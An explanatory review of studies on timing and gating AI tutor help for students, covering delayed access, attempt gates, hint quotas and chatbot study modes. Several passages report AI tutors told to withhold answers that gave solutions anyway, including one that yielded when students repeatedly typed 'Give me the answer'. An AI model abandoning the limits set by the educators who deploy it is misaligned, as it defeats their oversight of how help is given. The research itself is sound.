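Fischer and colleagues ran their experiment in February 2025 and analysed results from 334 university students. Everyone first spent 15 minutes on a five-page excerpt from an economics textbook and took a test on it, which measured their starting level. The students then had 25 minutes with a second, seven-page excerpt. Afterwards, they answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the AI tutor, earning €0.25 for each correct answer. The tutor used GPT-4 and searched the course material for relevant passages before replying.

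The researchers expected the delay to help, and they registered that prediction before collecting any data. They reasoned that many students enjoy chatting more than reading, so students with full access would turn to the tutor too early. They also expected students who had read something first to ask better questions and understand the answers better.

| | Tutor after 10 minutes (120 students) | Tutor throughout (102 students) |
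|---|---|---|
| Test score compared with no tutor (112 students) | +0.13 SD, not significant | +0.34 SD, p < 0.01 |
| Rough 95% confidence interval | −0.11 to 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Average reading time before the first prompt | 11.2 min | 5.7 min |
| Average number of prompts | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The scores are in standard deviations (SD). Compared with students without a tutor, students with full access scored 8.6% higher and those who had to wait scored 3.4% higher.

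The full-access tutor group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the restricted-access group (p = 0.066). The abstract says that full access "significantly outperforms" restricted access, but the result misses the usual 5% threshold, and the body of the paper calls it marginally significant. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.42. The trial therefore doesn't prove that waiting lowered scores, but it makes it unlikely that this particular delay raised them by any useful amount, as the researchers had predicted it would.

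The benefit of full access is better supported, and the essay trial at Middlebury College is consistent with it. The October 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports gains on unaided tests of 0.28 standard deviations immediately and 0.21 a week later. Because nobody in that trial had to wait for the chatbot, it supports early access over no access but doesn't show whether early access is better than delayed access.

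### A burst of questions at minute ten

Students with full access to the tutor read for almost six minutes on average before their first prompt, and they used it more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of prompts as soon as the tutor appeared, then gradually sent fewer.

Fischer and colleagues think questions had piled up during the ten minutes of reading. A student who doesn't understand a term on the first page may struggle with everything that depends on it, while a student with the tutor can clear it up and read on. The students also couldn't take notes, so anyone with a question in the third minute had to remember it until the tenth.

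This is plausible, but there would probably have been a burst of use anyway, because many of the 120 people waiting for the tutor would have tried it straight away, whether or not they were confused. The researchers didn't ask students what they had failed to understand before the tutor became available, or check whether the first prompts were about earlier pages.

They also give some weight to students who waited sending more prompts per minute of access. But the two groups sent similar numbers of prompts in total, and the students who waited had 15 minutes of access while the others had 25, which accounts for nearly all the difference in rate. 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reverses this difference, describing the prompts of students with full access as "more frequent".

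There is also little sign that full access led to deeper questions. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. Students with full access used a somewhat larger share of theirs for summaries and memory aids and a smaller share for understanding concepts, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. If the timing did matter, it may have been because students got answers when they needed them, even to ordinary questions.

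### Students thought they should wait even longer

After the test, Fischer and colleagues asked everyone how long a person should read before using the tutor in order to get the best score. Students without a tutor said about 17 minutes on average, and both tutor groups said about 15.5. So the students with full access, who got the highest scores, recommended reading for almost three times as long as they had read themselves.

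A course that asked its students when AI help should become available might therefore set a delay much longer than ten minutes. The researchers see this as a warning against building students' beliefs into the software. But their trial had no group that waited 15 minutes, and students with full access chose when to start asking, so it can't show that six minutes is the best time or that reading for longer before asking made students do worse.

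Students in the two tutor groups were about equally confident. Compared with students who had no tutor, those with full access raised their estimate of their own score by 0.20 standard deviations, and those who waited raised theirs by 0.22. The students who waited had a smaller actual gain, so Fischer and colleagues describe them as somewhat overconfident, but that description depends on a gap in test scores that may be due to chance. Some experiments with general-knowledge questions had found that people judge their own ability more accurately when help is delayed, but this study found no such improvement. Students who read for ten minutes without answering a question get little information about what they can do.

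Waiting didn't spoil students' enjoyment, either. Students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test more than students without a tutor, by 0.31 standard deviations. The increase for students with full access was 0.20 and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two tutor groups could be due to chance.

### A delay with nothing to attempt

The economics trial is weak evidence against deferred assistance as a programming course would use it. Its students had no problem to solve during the first ten minutes, so they had no wrong guess or failed draft to learn from. The maths and chess learners who benefited from trying first all had to commit to an answer or a move.

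Students who waited also had ten minutes less with the tutor. They asked as many questions as the others but had less time to read the answers and go back to the text.

The result is also hard to interpret as evidence against independent work, because students with full access worked independently for nearly six minutes on average before choosing to ask for help. In practice, the students who had to wait spent about five and a half more minutes reading and couldn't choose when to ask. The result might have been different if the students with full access had opened the tutor immediately, as many programming students do with ChatGPT.

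*Access Timing as Scaffolding* reports a reading experiment with the opposite result. In it, 105 university students read three short texts on social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each, and they had to get each question right before moving on. One group always had a chatbot, another never had it, and for the third, software controlled when to unlock it, based on the number of wrong answers and the time spent on the current text. The researchers had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for allowing help after a struggle and penalising it for allowing help too early.

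| | Chatbot always | Chatbot unlocked by the software | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Unaided test (out of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Average number of AI requests | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

Students whose access to the chatbot was controlled by the software did significantly better on the unaided test than those who always had access (p = 0.014), and about as well as those who never had it. Good timing probably doesn't explain all of this, because 43% of the students with controlled access never used the chatbot, so in practice that group was quite close to having no AI. The comparison mainly suggests that heavy use of the chatbot lowered test scores.

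The experimenter also made heavy use of the AI likely by strongly encouraging students to use it whenever it was available and mentioning that they could paste in the questions. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so a noisy session or one with weaker students would have affected the results for a whole condition. The statistical tests did not account for this.

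Even with these problems, the contrast with the Barcelona economics trial is informative. In Barcelona, the chatbot could answer the practice questions, and students who let it do so skipped the work that the test would require. The Berlin students had no practice questions to hand over. They could ask for a summary, but they would still have something to read. Early access may be fairly safe when the AI can only explain the material, and riskier when it can complete the exercise, as it can with most programming exercises. Nobody has compared the two directly by giving the same students a text with and without questions.

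The Barcelona software didn't solve the problem of students getting round the rule. One student admitted being "tempted to answer wrong purposely" to get access to the chatbot.

### Ten minutes or thirty for the same essay

Zhi and colleagues varied both how much time people had and when they could use AI. The 393 participants, recruited online in the United States, each played a city council member deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would help deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, ranging from an official brochure on the chemical's toxicity to an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, and had to write an essay defending their decision.

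Some participants had ten minutes and others had thirty. People in untimed pilot sessions had taken about twenty minutes on average, so ten minutes was about half the time the task normally required. Within each time limit, one group had a chatbot for the first third of the time, one had it throughout, one had it for the final third, and one never had it. The chatbot used GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded.

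With the ten-minute limit, "the final third" meant the last three minutes and twenty seconds. This was a time gate like the one in the economics trial, except that people could write the essay while they waited, although nobody checked that they had.

An essay gets one point for each valid argument on a list the task's creators had prepared from the documents, one for each reference to a document, and one for each comment on whether a source is trustworthy. It loses a point for each invented fact, writing error or repeated argument. A language model scored the essays. One of the researchers also scored the work of 100 participants by hand and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present.

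The recall score comes from a separate exercise after the essay, in which people summarised from memory as many of the seven documents as they could. They got one point for each correct main idea and half a point for a partly correct one.

| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
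| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

### Which of these differences could be chance

The effect of the timing of AI access on the essays depended on how much time people had (interaction F(3,381) = 6.39, p < 0.001). Because an interaction doesn't show which groups differed, Zhi and colleagues also compared the groups in pairs.

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot first or throughout scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end, who scored lowest of all. These were the only significant differences in essay scores within either time limit. People who started with the chatbot also scored about a point higher than those who never had it, but that could be due to chance. So the firm evidence for the abstract's claim that early access "improved performance under time pressure" is the comparison with people who had to wait.

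With thirty minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The groups that started without the chatbot had higher averages, though, and there is some reason to take that pattern seriously. Combining those two groups and comparing them with the two that started with the chatbot gives a gap of about 1.2 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.0. But the researchers don't report that comparison, and half of the people who started without the chatbot never got one.

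The most relevant comparison for deferral is between getting the chatbot in the final third of the session and having it throughout. People who waited scored 1.6 points lower with ten minutes, which is significant, and 1.1 points higher with thirty, which isn't. The twenty extra minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for people who had to wait and by 1.2 for people with constant access, a difference of 2.7 points (rough 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.3). The evidence that a longer session reduces the disadvantage of waiting is therefore much stronger than the evidence that waiting is the better choice in a long session.

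Most people who had to wait for the chatbot in the ten-minute version got little from it. In that group, 38% said they had made little or no use of it, and people added an average of only 0.68 arguments to their essays in about the last three minutes. They even scored lower on average than people who never had a chatbot. This difference wasn't significant, but it could be real if some of them put off working on the essay because they knew help was coming.

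When participants had thirty minutes, late access to the chatbot seems to have helped them check their essays. People who got it at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those without it and made about as many arguments. One participant, who had written an essay against the offer, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept it, then added a point about immediate financial relief. Of the 48 people in this group, 15 made their essays more balanced during the final ten minutes. People with constant access had similar scores for one-sidedness but made fewer arguments, which leaves less room for one side to outnumber the other.

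### Better essays aren't the same as better learning

People who had the chatbot throughout the thirty-minute session saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies, but their essays contained only 4.4. They also opened fewer documents while writing than people without AI (2.4 compared with 3.6). Zhi and colleagues suggest that people settled on ideas about the case from the chatbot's first answers and became less inclined to look further. People may also have thought their essays were good enough.

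The recall results support the view that people with early access took in less. Among people given thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it. Those who had it for only the first third also remembered less than those who never had it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Recall among people who waited fell in between and didn't differ significantly from any other group's. Among people given ten minutes, recall was poor in all four groups, with no significant differences between them.

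Neither measure shows whether anyone became better at weighing evidence. The chatbot contributed to the essays in three of the four groups, and the recall exercise tested memory of seven documents a few minutes after people had read them.

Chen and colleagues tested a much longer wait in their course on mathematical proof. They randomly assigned 153 students to get a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool after either the first or the second midterm exam. While only the earlier group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the next exam, which they took without AI, so there was no sign that the students who waited had learned less.

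The ten-minute essay experiment might have had similar results if it had ended with an unaided test. Waiting for AI help clearly made the essays worse, but a teacher who sets an essay as practice may care more about what students can do the following week.

### Time pressure when an attempt unlocks the AI

A fixed delay is especially awkward for someone in a hurry because it takes the same share of the session however fast they work, whereas an attempt gate lets quick learners get help sooner. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested an attempt gate with logic puzzles. Participants chose medicines for a series of sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each one's symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and others saw it only after making a first choice, which they could then change.

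The figures below come from the second of two experiments, in which 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. Over-reliance here means agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

| | AI first, no timer | Own answer first, no timer | AI first, timer | Own answer first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 79 s | 41 s | 55 s |
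| Over-reliance | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to any of these measures. With a timer, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were significantly faster and relied on it significantly more when it was wrong, while accuracy was about the same in both groups. At these speeds, people could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the AI first and 22 with an attempt first. Requiring an attempt therefore slowed people down without making them less accurate, whereas having to wait a fixed time for the AI in the ten-minute essay task made the essays worse.

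Swaroop and colleagues also looked at participants who saw a mixture of the two designs under time pressure. Those who tended to follow wrong advice got 70% of the hard puzzles right when they answered first, compared with 55% when the AI went first. The rest did about equally well either way and were faster with the AI first. This analysis was exploratory, and puzzles that take under a minute are very different from debugging a program. Still, it suggests that time pressure isn't always a good reason to drop the first attempt, because people in a hurry are also the most likely to accept a bad suggestion.

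### What researchers have tested and what is still a guess

Delay seems to hurt under four conditions, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for the task | Essays with 10 or 30 minutes | Tested by random assignment, for quality of work but not for learning |
| Nothing to attempt while waiting | Opposite results in two reading experiments | Conjecture, since the experiments differed in many other ways |
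| Questions left to pile up | The burst of prompts at minute ten | Conjecture, since nobody measured students' unanswered questions |
| Low prior knowledge | Larger benefits from an AI tutor among weaker students | Conjecture about delay, since researchers pooled the two tutor groups |

Time pressure depends on both the task and the time available. The first hint-writing exercise took students a median of almost 28 minutes with deferred assistance and 11 without AI. If an instructor gave the same exercise in the last 15 minutes of a class, most students would have enough time to write a hint alone but might not have enough to then compare it with the AI's version and revise it.

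Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the economics result. Seven pages in 25 minutes is a fairly comfortable pace, even for difficult material, and the students couldn't leave early. If the session was long enough, the essay experiment suggests the delay should have done no harm or even helped. A better explanation seems to be that the students had nothing to attempt. Unanswered questions may also have contributed, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

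The argument that waiting is worse for students with low prior knowledge rests partly on the worked-example effect, which suggests that beginners gain little from struggling with material they can't yet organise. Fischer and colleagues also found that the tutor helped students with low scores on the first test by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Humanities students, who had the lowest scores without a tutor, gained the most, while economics and management students gained almost nothing. These comparisons suggest that weaker students need the tutor more, but they combine students who waited with students who didn't, so they can't show whether ten minutes without it does weaker students more harm. The researchers' original argument for waiting could even apply most strongly to these students, since someone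 who knows nothing about a topic may have to read for a while before they can ask a sensible question.

Self-control could matter as well. The tutor raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations among students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the experiment, and had no measurable effect on those who cared more. Of the five interactions tested, only this one was significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. Students who are easily bored might benefit from a gate that keeps them reading, or they might stop concentrating until the tutor appears. The trial had just over 100 students in each tutor group, which was too few to tell.

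## How can a programming course build in a first attempt?

A course can lock the AI's help until a student has submitted some code, written down what seems wrong, waited, or finished an earlier step. It can also make help available from the start but limit how much a student can use. These designs are all easy to program, but there is little evidence that they help students program better without AI, and none of them stops a student from opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

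| Design | What unlocks the help | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt gate | A draft, or code the student has run | Better hints than with no AI, but no clear advantage over on-demand help |
| Written diagnosis | A sentence or two about the problem | More reflection, but no measured gain in the next submission |
| Time gate | A set number of minutes | Mixed results, from reading and essay-writing |
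| Quota | Nothing, but the hints run out | Records of use, with no comparison group |
| Staged help | Finishing the previous step | No significant gain in unaided scores |

### A locked hint is safer than an instruction to a chatbot

In the hint-writing trial, Singh and colleagues stored the AI's hints in a database, and the exercise page fetched them when needed. To defer a hint, a course only has to block that request until the student submits a draft. If the page instead loads the hint at the start and hides it, a student can find it in the page's source code.

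Simply telling a chatbot not to give answers is easier to get around. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a GPT-4o tutor for mathematical proof that was instructed to withhold answers and ask guiding questions. Students who pasted in their homework didn't get a solution immediately, but they could get one by repeatedly typing "Give me the answer". In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), a small OpenAI model that was supposed to teach programming gave an immediate solution in 21% of cases and a partial one in another 33%. A stronger model may follow such instructions more reliably, but students can still keep trying to persuade it to give the answer.

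The instructor also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Software can easily check that a student has changed the code and run it, but renaming a variable would pass that check. A language model could judge whether the attempt was serious, though it might sometimes lock out a student who was trying hard but badly confused. Some designers avoid the problem by making the attempt optional. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), for example, describes a quiz mode that makes trying first convenient but doesn't require it.

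### Help that depends on the state of the student's code

A strict attempt gate gives nothing to a student who can't start. Scholz, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Partnering with AI*, describe a less strict system for Python exercises, in which students can always ask for help but get different help depending on their progress:

| Student's code | Help the student gets |
|---|---|
| None yet | Encouragement to ask a specific question, then guiding questions. Students who do ask one get help with it. |
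| Fails the tests | Detailed guidance for weaker students, including pieces of code, and broader hints for stronger ones |
| Passes the tests | Complete code if useful, with deeper explanations for weaker students and further challenges for stronger ones |

A student who hasn't attempted the chickenpox function might get the question "Which children should the denominator count?", while one who has tried and failed might see part of the corrected line.

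The system splits the work between several AI prompts. One checks whether the student is trying to exploit the system, another analyses the errors in failing code, and another writes the feedback. Ten more then check the feedback against the teaching rules, and at least seven must approve it before the student sees it.

Eight German secondary-school teachers rated the system's feedback on made-up student requests, giving it an average of 3.84 out of 5 for teaching quality and 3.89 for effectiveness. One of the eight had also given the interview that shaped the rules. Scholz and colleagues didn't test the system with students, so the ratings are a reason to try this approach but don't show that students learn more from it.

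### Seven ways to make students work for the AI's code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, looked for ways to let students have AI-written code but make them think about it before they could use it. They built seven:

| Technique | What the student has to do |
|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Type over each line of the AI's code while explanations appear |
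| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Put scrambled lines in the right order, with the right indentation |
| Verify-and-Review | Find and fix three or four errors added by the AI |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turn an outline in ordinary language into Python |
| Explain-before-Usage | Read the code and answer questions about it |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Work out each step before the matching line appears |
| Trace-and-Predict | Step through the visible code and predict the values of variables |

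In the first experiment, 82 students from a data-structures course did four practice tasks with either one of these techniques or ordinary AI-generated code and an explanation. They then had up to 20 minutes for each of two similar tasks without AI. Each group had only ten or eleven students.

Lead-and-Reveal had the highest average on the unaided tasks, at 58.3, compared with 31.5 for ordinary AI code. Solve-Code-Puzzle and Trace-and-Predict both averaged 54.1. None of these differences was statistically significant. For Lead-and-Reveal, the p-value was 0.058, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues set a threshold of 0.007 because they made seven comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from about −1 to 54 points, so the experiment gave only a very imprecise estimate of the effect.

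With Lead-and-Reveal, the AI writes the whole program first but keeps it hidden. For the chickenpox function, it might first ask which children to select. If the student chooses "keep those with at least one dose of the vaccine", the line that filters the table appears, with an explanation of how it fits into the solution. The AI might then ask which two groups to count. Students get a few tries at each question before the system gives them the answer. They chose from several options in the first version, but in the revised version they wrote a short answer and got feedback on it.

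The second experiment compared the revised Lead-and-Reveal with a revised Trace-and-Predict and ordinary AI code. Each of the 42 students used all three, on different topics, and then filled in missing lines of code without AI.

| | Ordinary AI code | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unaided score | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the technique | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
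| Task load (higher is more demanding) | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

This time Lead-and-Reveal had the lowest average score, although the differences were again not significant (p = 0.15). Its large advantage in the first experiment may have been mostly luck, since the best of seven small groups will often look better than it is. The techniques and tests had also changed between the experiments, and each student now did only one warm-up and one main task with each technique.

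Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, mainly because students' confidence in their ability to write similar code matched their scores better than with the other two techniques, without a higher task load. But the correlation between confidence and scores was a weak 0.26, and the researchers don't report a test of whether it differs from 0.16. The p-value of 0.017 also seems to come from treating each student's two test tasks as independent, which gives 84 results instead of 42. With 42 results, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.10.

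In the second experiment, students with Trace-and-Predict saw the AI's code before they started work and scored slightly higher than students who worked first, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that hiding the code is better. However, the two techniques also asked for different kinds of work, and Trace-and-Predict took students almost 50% longer.

Better evidence for hiding the solution may come from CodeTailor, an earlier tool that gives students the corrected program as a scrambled puzzle. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that its developers found students learned more from it than from seeing the code directly.

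Any technique that leads students to a fixed solution also forces those with a good plan of their own to drop it and work out the AI's. Ten of the 42 students complained that Lead-and-Reveal was inflexible, and in the first experiment one student felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing".

### A hint can reveal too little

Many courses release help in stages, starting with a vague hint and ending with the answer. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single piece of help should reveal. They asked 132 adults to put six objects in the right order using logical clues. Participants worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI help, and then alone again.

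Those with AI could ask for help once per puzzle, which took 0.2 points off their score if they solved it. The AI revealed the position of one object to one group and the positions of three to another. Without the clues, six objects can go in 720 orders. Revealing one position leaves 120, and revealing three leaves six. The AI was always right, but it chose objects at random, so it sometimes revealed a position that was already obvious from the clues.

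The group that could see three positions placed more objects correctly per minute while they had help (p < 0.10), and did about as well as the group without AI after the help was removed. The group that could see only one position did not clearly benefit from the help and did worse after it was removed, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

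In the final phase, participants who could see three positions placed 5.19 objects per minute if they had started out stronger and 2.63 if they had started out weaker. Without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. Weaker participants also asked for help sooner and more often, on 37% of puzzles compared with 22% for stronger participants. Hints that reveal more may therefore widen the gap between students, but Wu and colleagues tested the gap within each group and did not test whether it was larger with AI.

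Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people with similar starting scores who never asked. Light users did about as well as people with similar starting scores who never asked. People chose how often to ask, so heavy users may have found the puzzles harder to learn for reasons the starting scores didn't capture.

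The results may not carry over to programming hints, because a revealed position is part of the answer, whereas a good programming hint explains something. They still give some reason to avoid hints such as "check your calculation", which interrupt a student debugging the chickenpox function but don't narrow down the problem.

Stages also fail if students can click straight through them. In the first experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, the hints for Verify-and-Review became more explicit with each click, and one student said they turned into "straight-up corrections". A course could require students to change their code and run it before each new hint.

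### Quotas limit help but don't make students try first

In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) let 102 data-science students request up to five AI hints per question. Students could ask for help with planning, debugging or improving working code, and the system encouraged them to describe their progress before each hint. The 76 students who used the system requested 725 hints, an average of about two for each question on which they asked for any, so most of them probably never reached the limit. Students could use all five hints before writing any code.

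Students spent a median of 14 minutes on their next step after a planning hint, compared with 7 after a debugging hint. They also rated planning hints higher and returned to them more often. Students who asked for planning hints tended to get better grades, but stronger students asked for more of them, so the hints may not explain the better grades.

*Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes a later course in which 82 students could get one planning hint, three debugging hints and one optimisation hint from an AI per question. If they found a hint unhelpful, they could ask an instructor. Students rated 146 of the 673 hints unhelpful but asked an instructor about only 16 of these, perhaps because instructors took an average of 13.5 hours to reply while the AI took about 20 seconds.

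The students kept coding while they waited for the instructor, but they solved the problem in only four of the 16 cases before the reply arrived. A delay may not be enough to get students unstuck, even when they use it well. The instructors' replies were also wrong or insufficient about half the time. Neither study compared a quota with unlimited hints, so it isn't known whether quotas help students learn.

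### Teaching students how to ask

Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, tried to change students' habits instead of restricting the software. The 18 students, in a class in the Netherlands, had a chatbot next to their code. Students who spent a larger share of their messages before the midterm exam asking for solutions tended to get lower grades (correlation −0.85).

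The researchers then led a class discussion about the difference between asking for an answer and asking for just enough help to continue. They also went over students' messages with them one by one. Afterwards, requests for solutions made up a smaller share of messages (p = 0.036, among the 14 students with data for both periods). Before the lesson, students often hit an error, asked for a fix and pasted it in. Afterwards, they more often consulted the chatbot when their code was already working, probably to plan the next step.

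The average exam grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.083). One student switched from mostly asking for solutions to mostly asking for explanations, but their grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues suggest that better questions can't make up for gaps in basic knowledge.

They also say the lesson directly caused the change in behaviour, which is too strong. The only comparison group was a class at another school, and students may have changed their habits anyway after the midterm. Still, students can take a habit with them to any chatbot, which is an advantage over a gate.

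### Half the students asked for the solution when they could

Instructors worry that students will abandon a strict AI tutor for ChatGPT. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues share this concern in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025), but they didn't measure how many students left. They gave 885 students in an introductory C course a chatbot that withheld code unless students clicked a "See Solution" button.

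Half the students pressed the button for at least one of three exercises, and 14% pressed it for all three. That 14% averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for students who never pressed it. Weaker students probably needed more help, so the gap doesn't mean the button harmed their learning.

Students said they pressed it because they were stuck, wanted to check a finished answer, or were short of time. One student wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Many who didn't press it said the restricted chatbot had been enough or that they would learn more by solving the problem themselves.

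The restricted chatbot was also at an unfair disadvantage because it could see the student's code but not the exercise instructions, while the version that gave solutions could see both. Some students may have pressed the button because the restricted hints were poor rather than because they objected to the restriction.

Other trials suggest that restrictions don't always frustrate students, who seem to mind pointless or confusing work more than having to think. In the Munich programming trial, students whose AI tutor withheld solutions were about as frustrated as those with ChatGPT. In the first experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who had to find errors added by the AI rated their frustration at 72.7, compared with 46.7 for ordinary AI code, though the difference missed the researchers' strict threshold. Students also complained about retyping code, which one called "extremely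 annoying".

### The chatbot in the other window

An attempt gate can't stop a student from pasting the exercise into another chatbot and submitting its answer as a first attempt. Singh and colleagues relied on an honour code that students signed at the start of the course, but the signatures don't show whether students followed it.

When writing hints in that trial, students without AI missed every mistake far more often than GPT-4 did, so probably not many of them secretly used GPT-4. They could still have used the weaker free version of ChatGPT, and the hints don't show whether deferred students wrote their own first drafts.

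Researchers know more about compliance in supervised sessions. In the second experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students worked remotely but shared their screens with the experimenter. The students in Kapoor and colleagues' study had more than a week to finish at home and could have used any tool. Kapoor and colleagues argue that these students had little reason to cheat, because the exercise was worth 0.1% of the course grade and they could see the solution without a penalty.

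Asking students directly probably misses some cheating, though some of the Middlebury students did admit to it. Students are likely to comply less when homework counts for more and nobody is watching. A course can reduce the incentive to cheat by giving few marks for the exercise and testing the same skill under supervision.

### Students can usually switch study modes off

The main chatbots now have learning modes, but these are a poor substitute for a gate. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, promising "step by step guidance instead of quick answers" in *Introducing study mode* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* (as of November 2026), the chatbot may ask students what they already know, where they got stuck or what step they would try next. But it may also answer directly, and students can normally leave the mode by deleting its icon from the message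 box.

Some universities with ChatGPT Edu can require study mode in ordinary conversations, and parents can schedule it for new conversations on a teenager's linked account. Neither setting applies to custom chatbots (GPTs) or Projects (folders of related chats), so a student may be able to use ChatGPT without study mode by opening one of these.

Gemini's version, Guided Learning, is also optional. Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* tells users to select it below the text box before they enter a question.

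*TeachLM* (2025) reports informal tests of these two modes and Claude's Learning Mode. None of the three spent much time finding out what the student knew or wanted to learn. ChatGPT still gave away answers "with minimal prompting". When the student was confused, Claude and Gemini kept rephrasing the explanation without finding out why. The tests are from October 2025, so the modes may have improved since.

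A later test, Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), suggests that the problem remained in February 2026. The tester found ChatGPT useful for specific mathematics questions. For example, it identified a wrong exponent and explained how to correct it. With an essay, its replies included a promise not to do the writing, but after the tester submitted an opening paragraph, it produced a polished rewrite that a student could have copied. The tester had made an attempt first, but the AI then did the revision, which the student needed to practise next.

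Newer models often ask for an attempt when they act as tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) used automatic rules to look for this in tutoring sessions for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Claude Opus 5 asked for an early attempt in 85% of sessions, GPT-5.5 in 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 59%. However, Claude and GPT also gave a long solution after a student's reply in about 95% of sessions, and Gemini did so in 41%. The sessions didn't test the companies' study modes, and the rules didn't measure how well the models taught. A request is also much weaker than a gate, because a student who replies "I don't know" may still get the solution.

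### One assignment from release to hint

Suppose an instructor sets the chickenpox function as a debugging exercise. The student sees the faulty code, the instructions and a failing test, in which the function returns 0.05 instead of about 0.0526316. The hint button is locked, and a note beside it explains that the button will unlock once the student has changed the code, run it and written a sentence about what might be wrong.

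The student suspects the filter and changes `> 0` to `>= 1`. Doses are always whole numbers, so the result is still 0.05. The student writes, "I think it's counting the wrong children," and the button unlocks. The AI's hint is, "Look at `len(vaccinated)`. Does the assignment ask you to divide by all of these children?"

The student changes the denominator to the vaccinated children who stayed well and gets 0.05263. The test still fails, and the next hint stays locked until the student makes another change. The student sees from the missing digits that the code is rounding, removes the rounding and passes. The AI's full solution then appears for comparison. A student who can't start can open a worked example with a different function after five minutes.

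| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Require an attempt before the hint | Experiments in mathematics and chess, and one in programming with Google, but no clear gain in unaided scores from deferring AI help in programming |
| Accept a brief attempt | Experiments with trivia and word puzzles |
| Ask for a written diagnosis | Trials that found more reflection but no better performance |
| Show the failing test throughout | Students in Auckland often fixed AI bugs when a test failed, but there was no comparison group |
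| Point to one specific fault | Weak evidence from logic puzzles that hints can reveal too little |
| Require a new change before each further hint | Judgement |
| Offer a worked example to students who can't start | Experiments with beginners, though the five-minute wait is a guess |
| Show the full solution after the test passes | Teachers' ratings of a similar system |
| Set no quota | Judgement, since nobody has compared a quota with unlimited hints |

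The instructor should try the exercise with a few students before finalizing these rules. If most of them open the worked example, the function is probably too hard for the class. If they change one character and write "don't know" to get the hint, the course may need to ask for a more specific diagnosis, such as which line they suspect.
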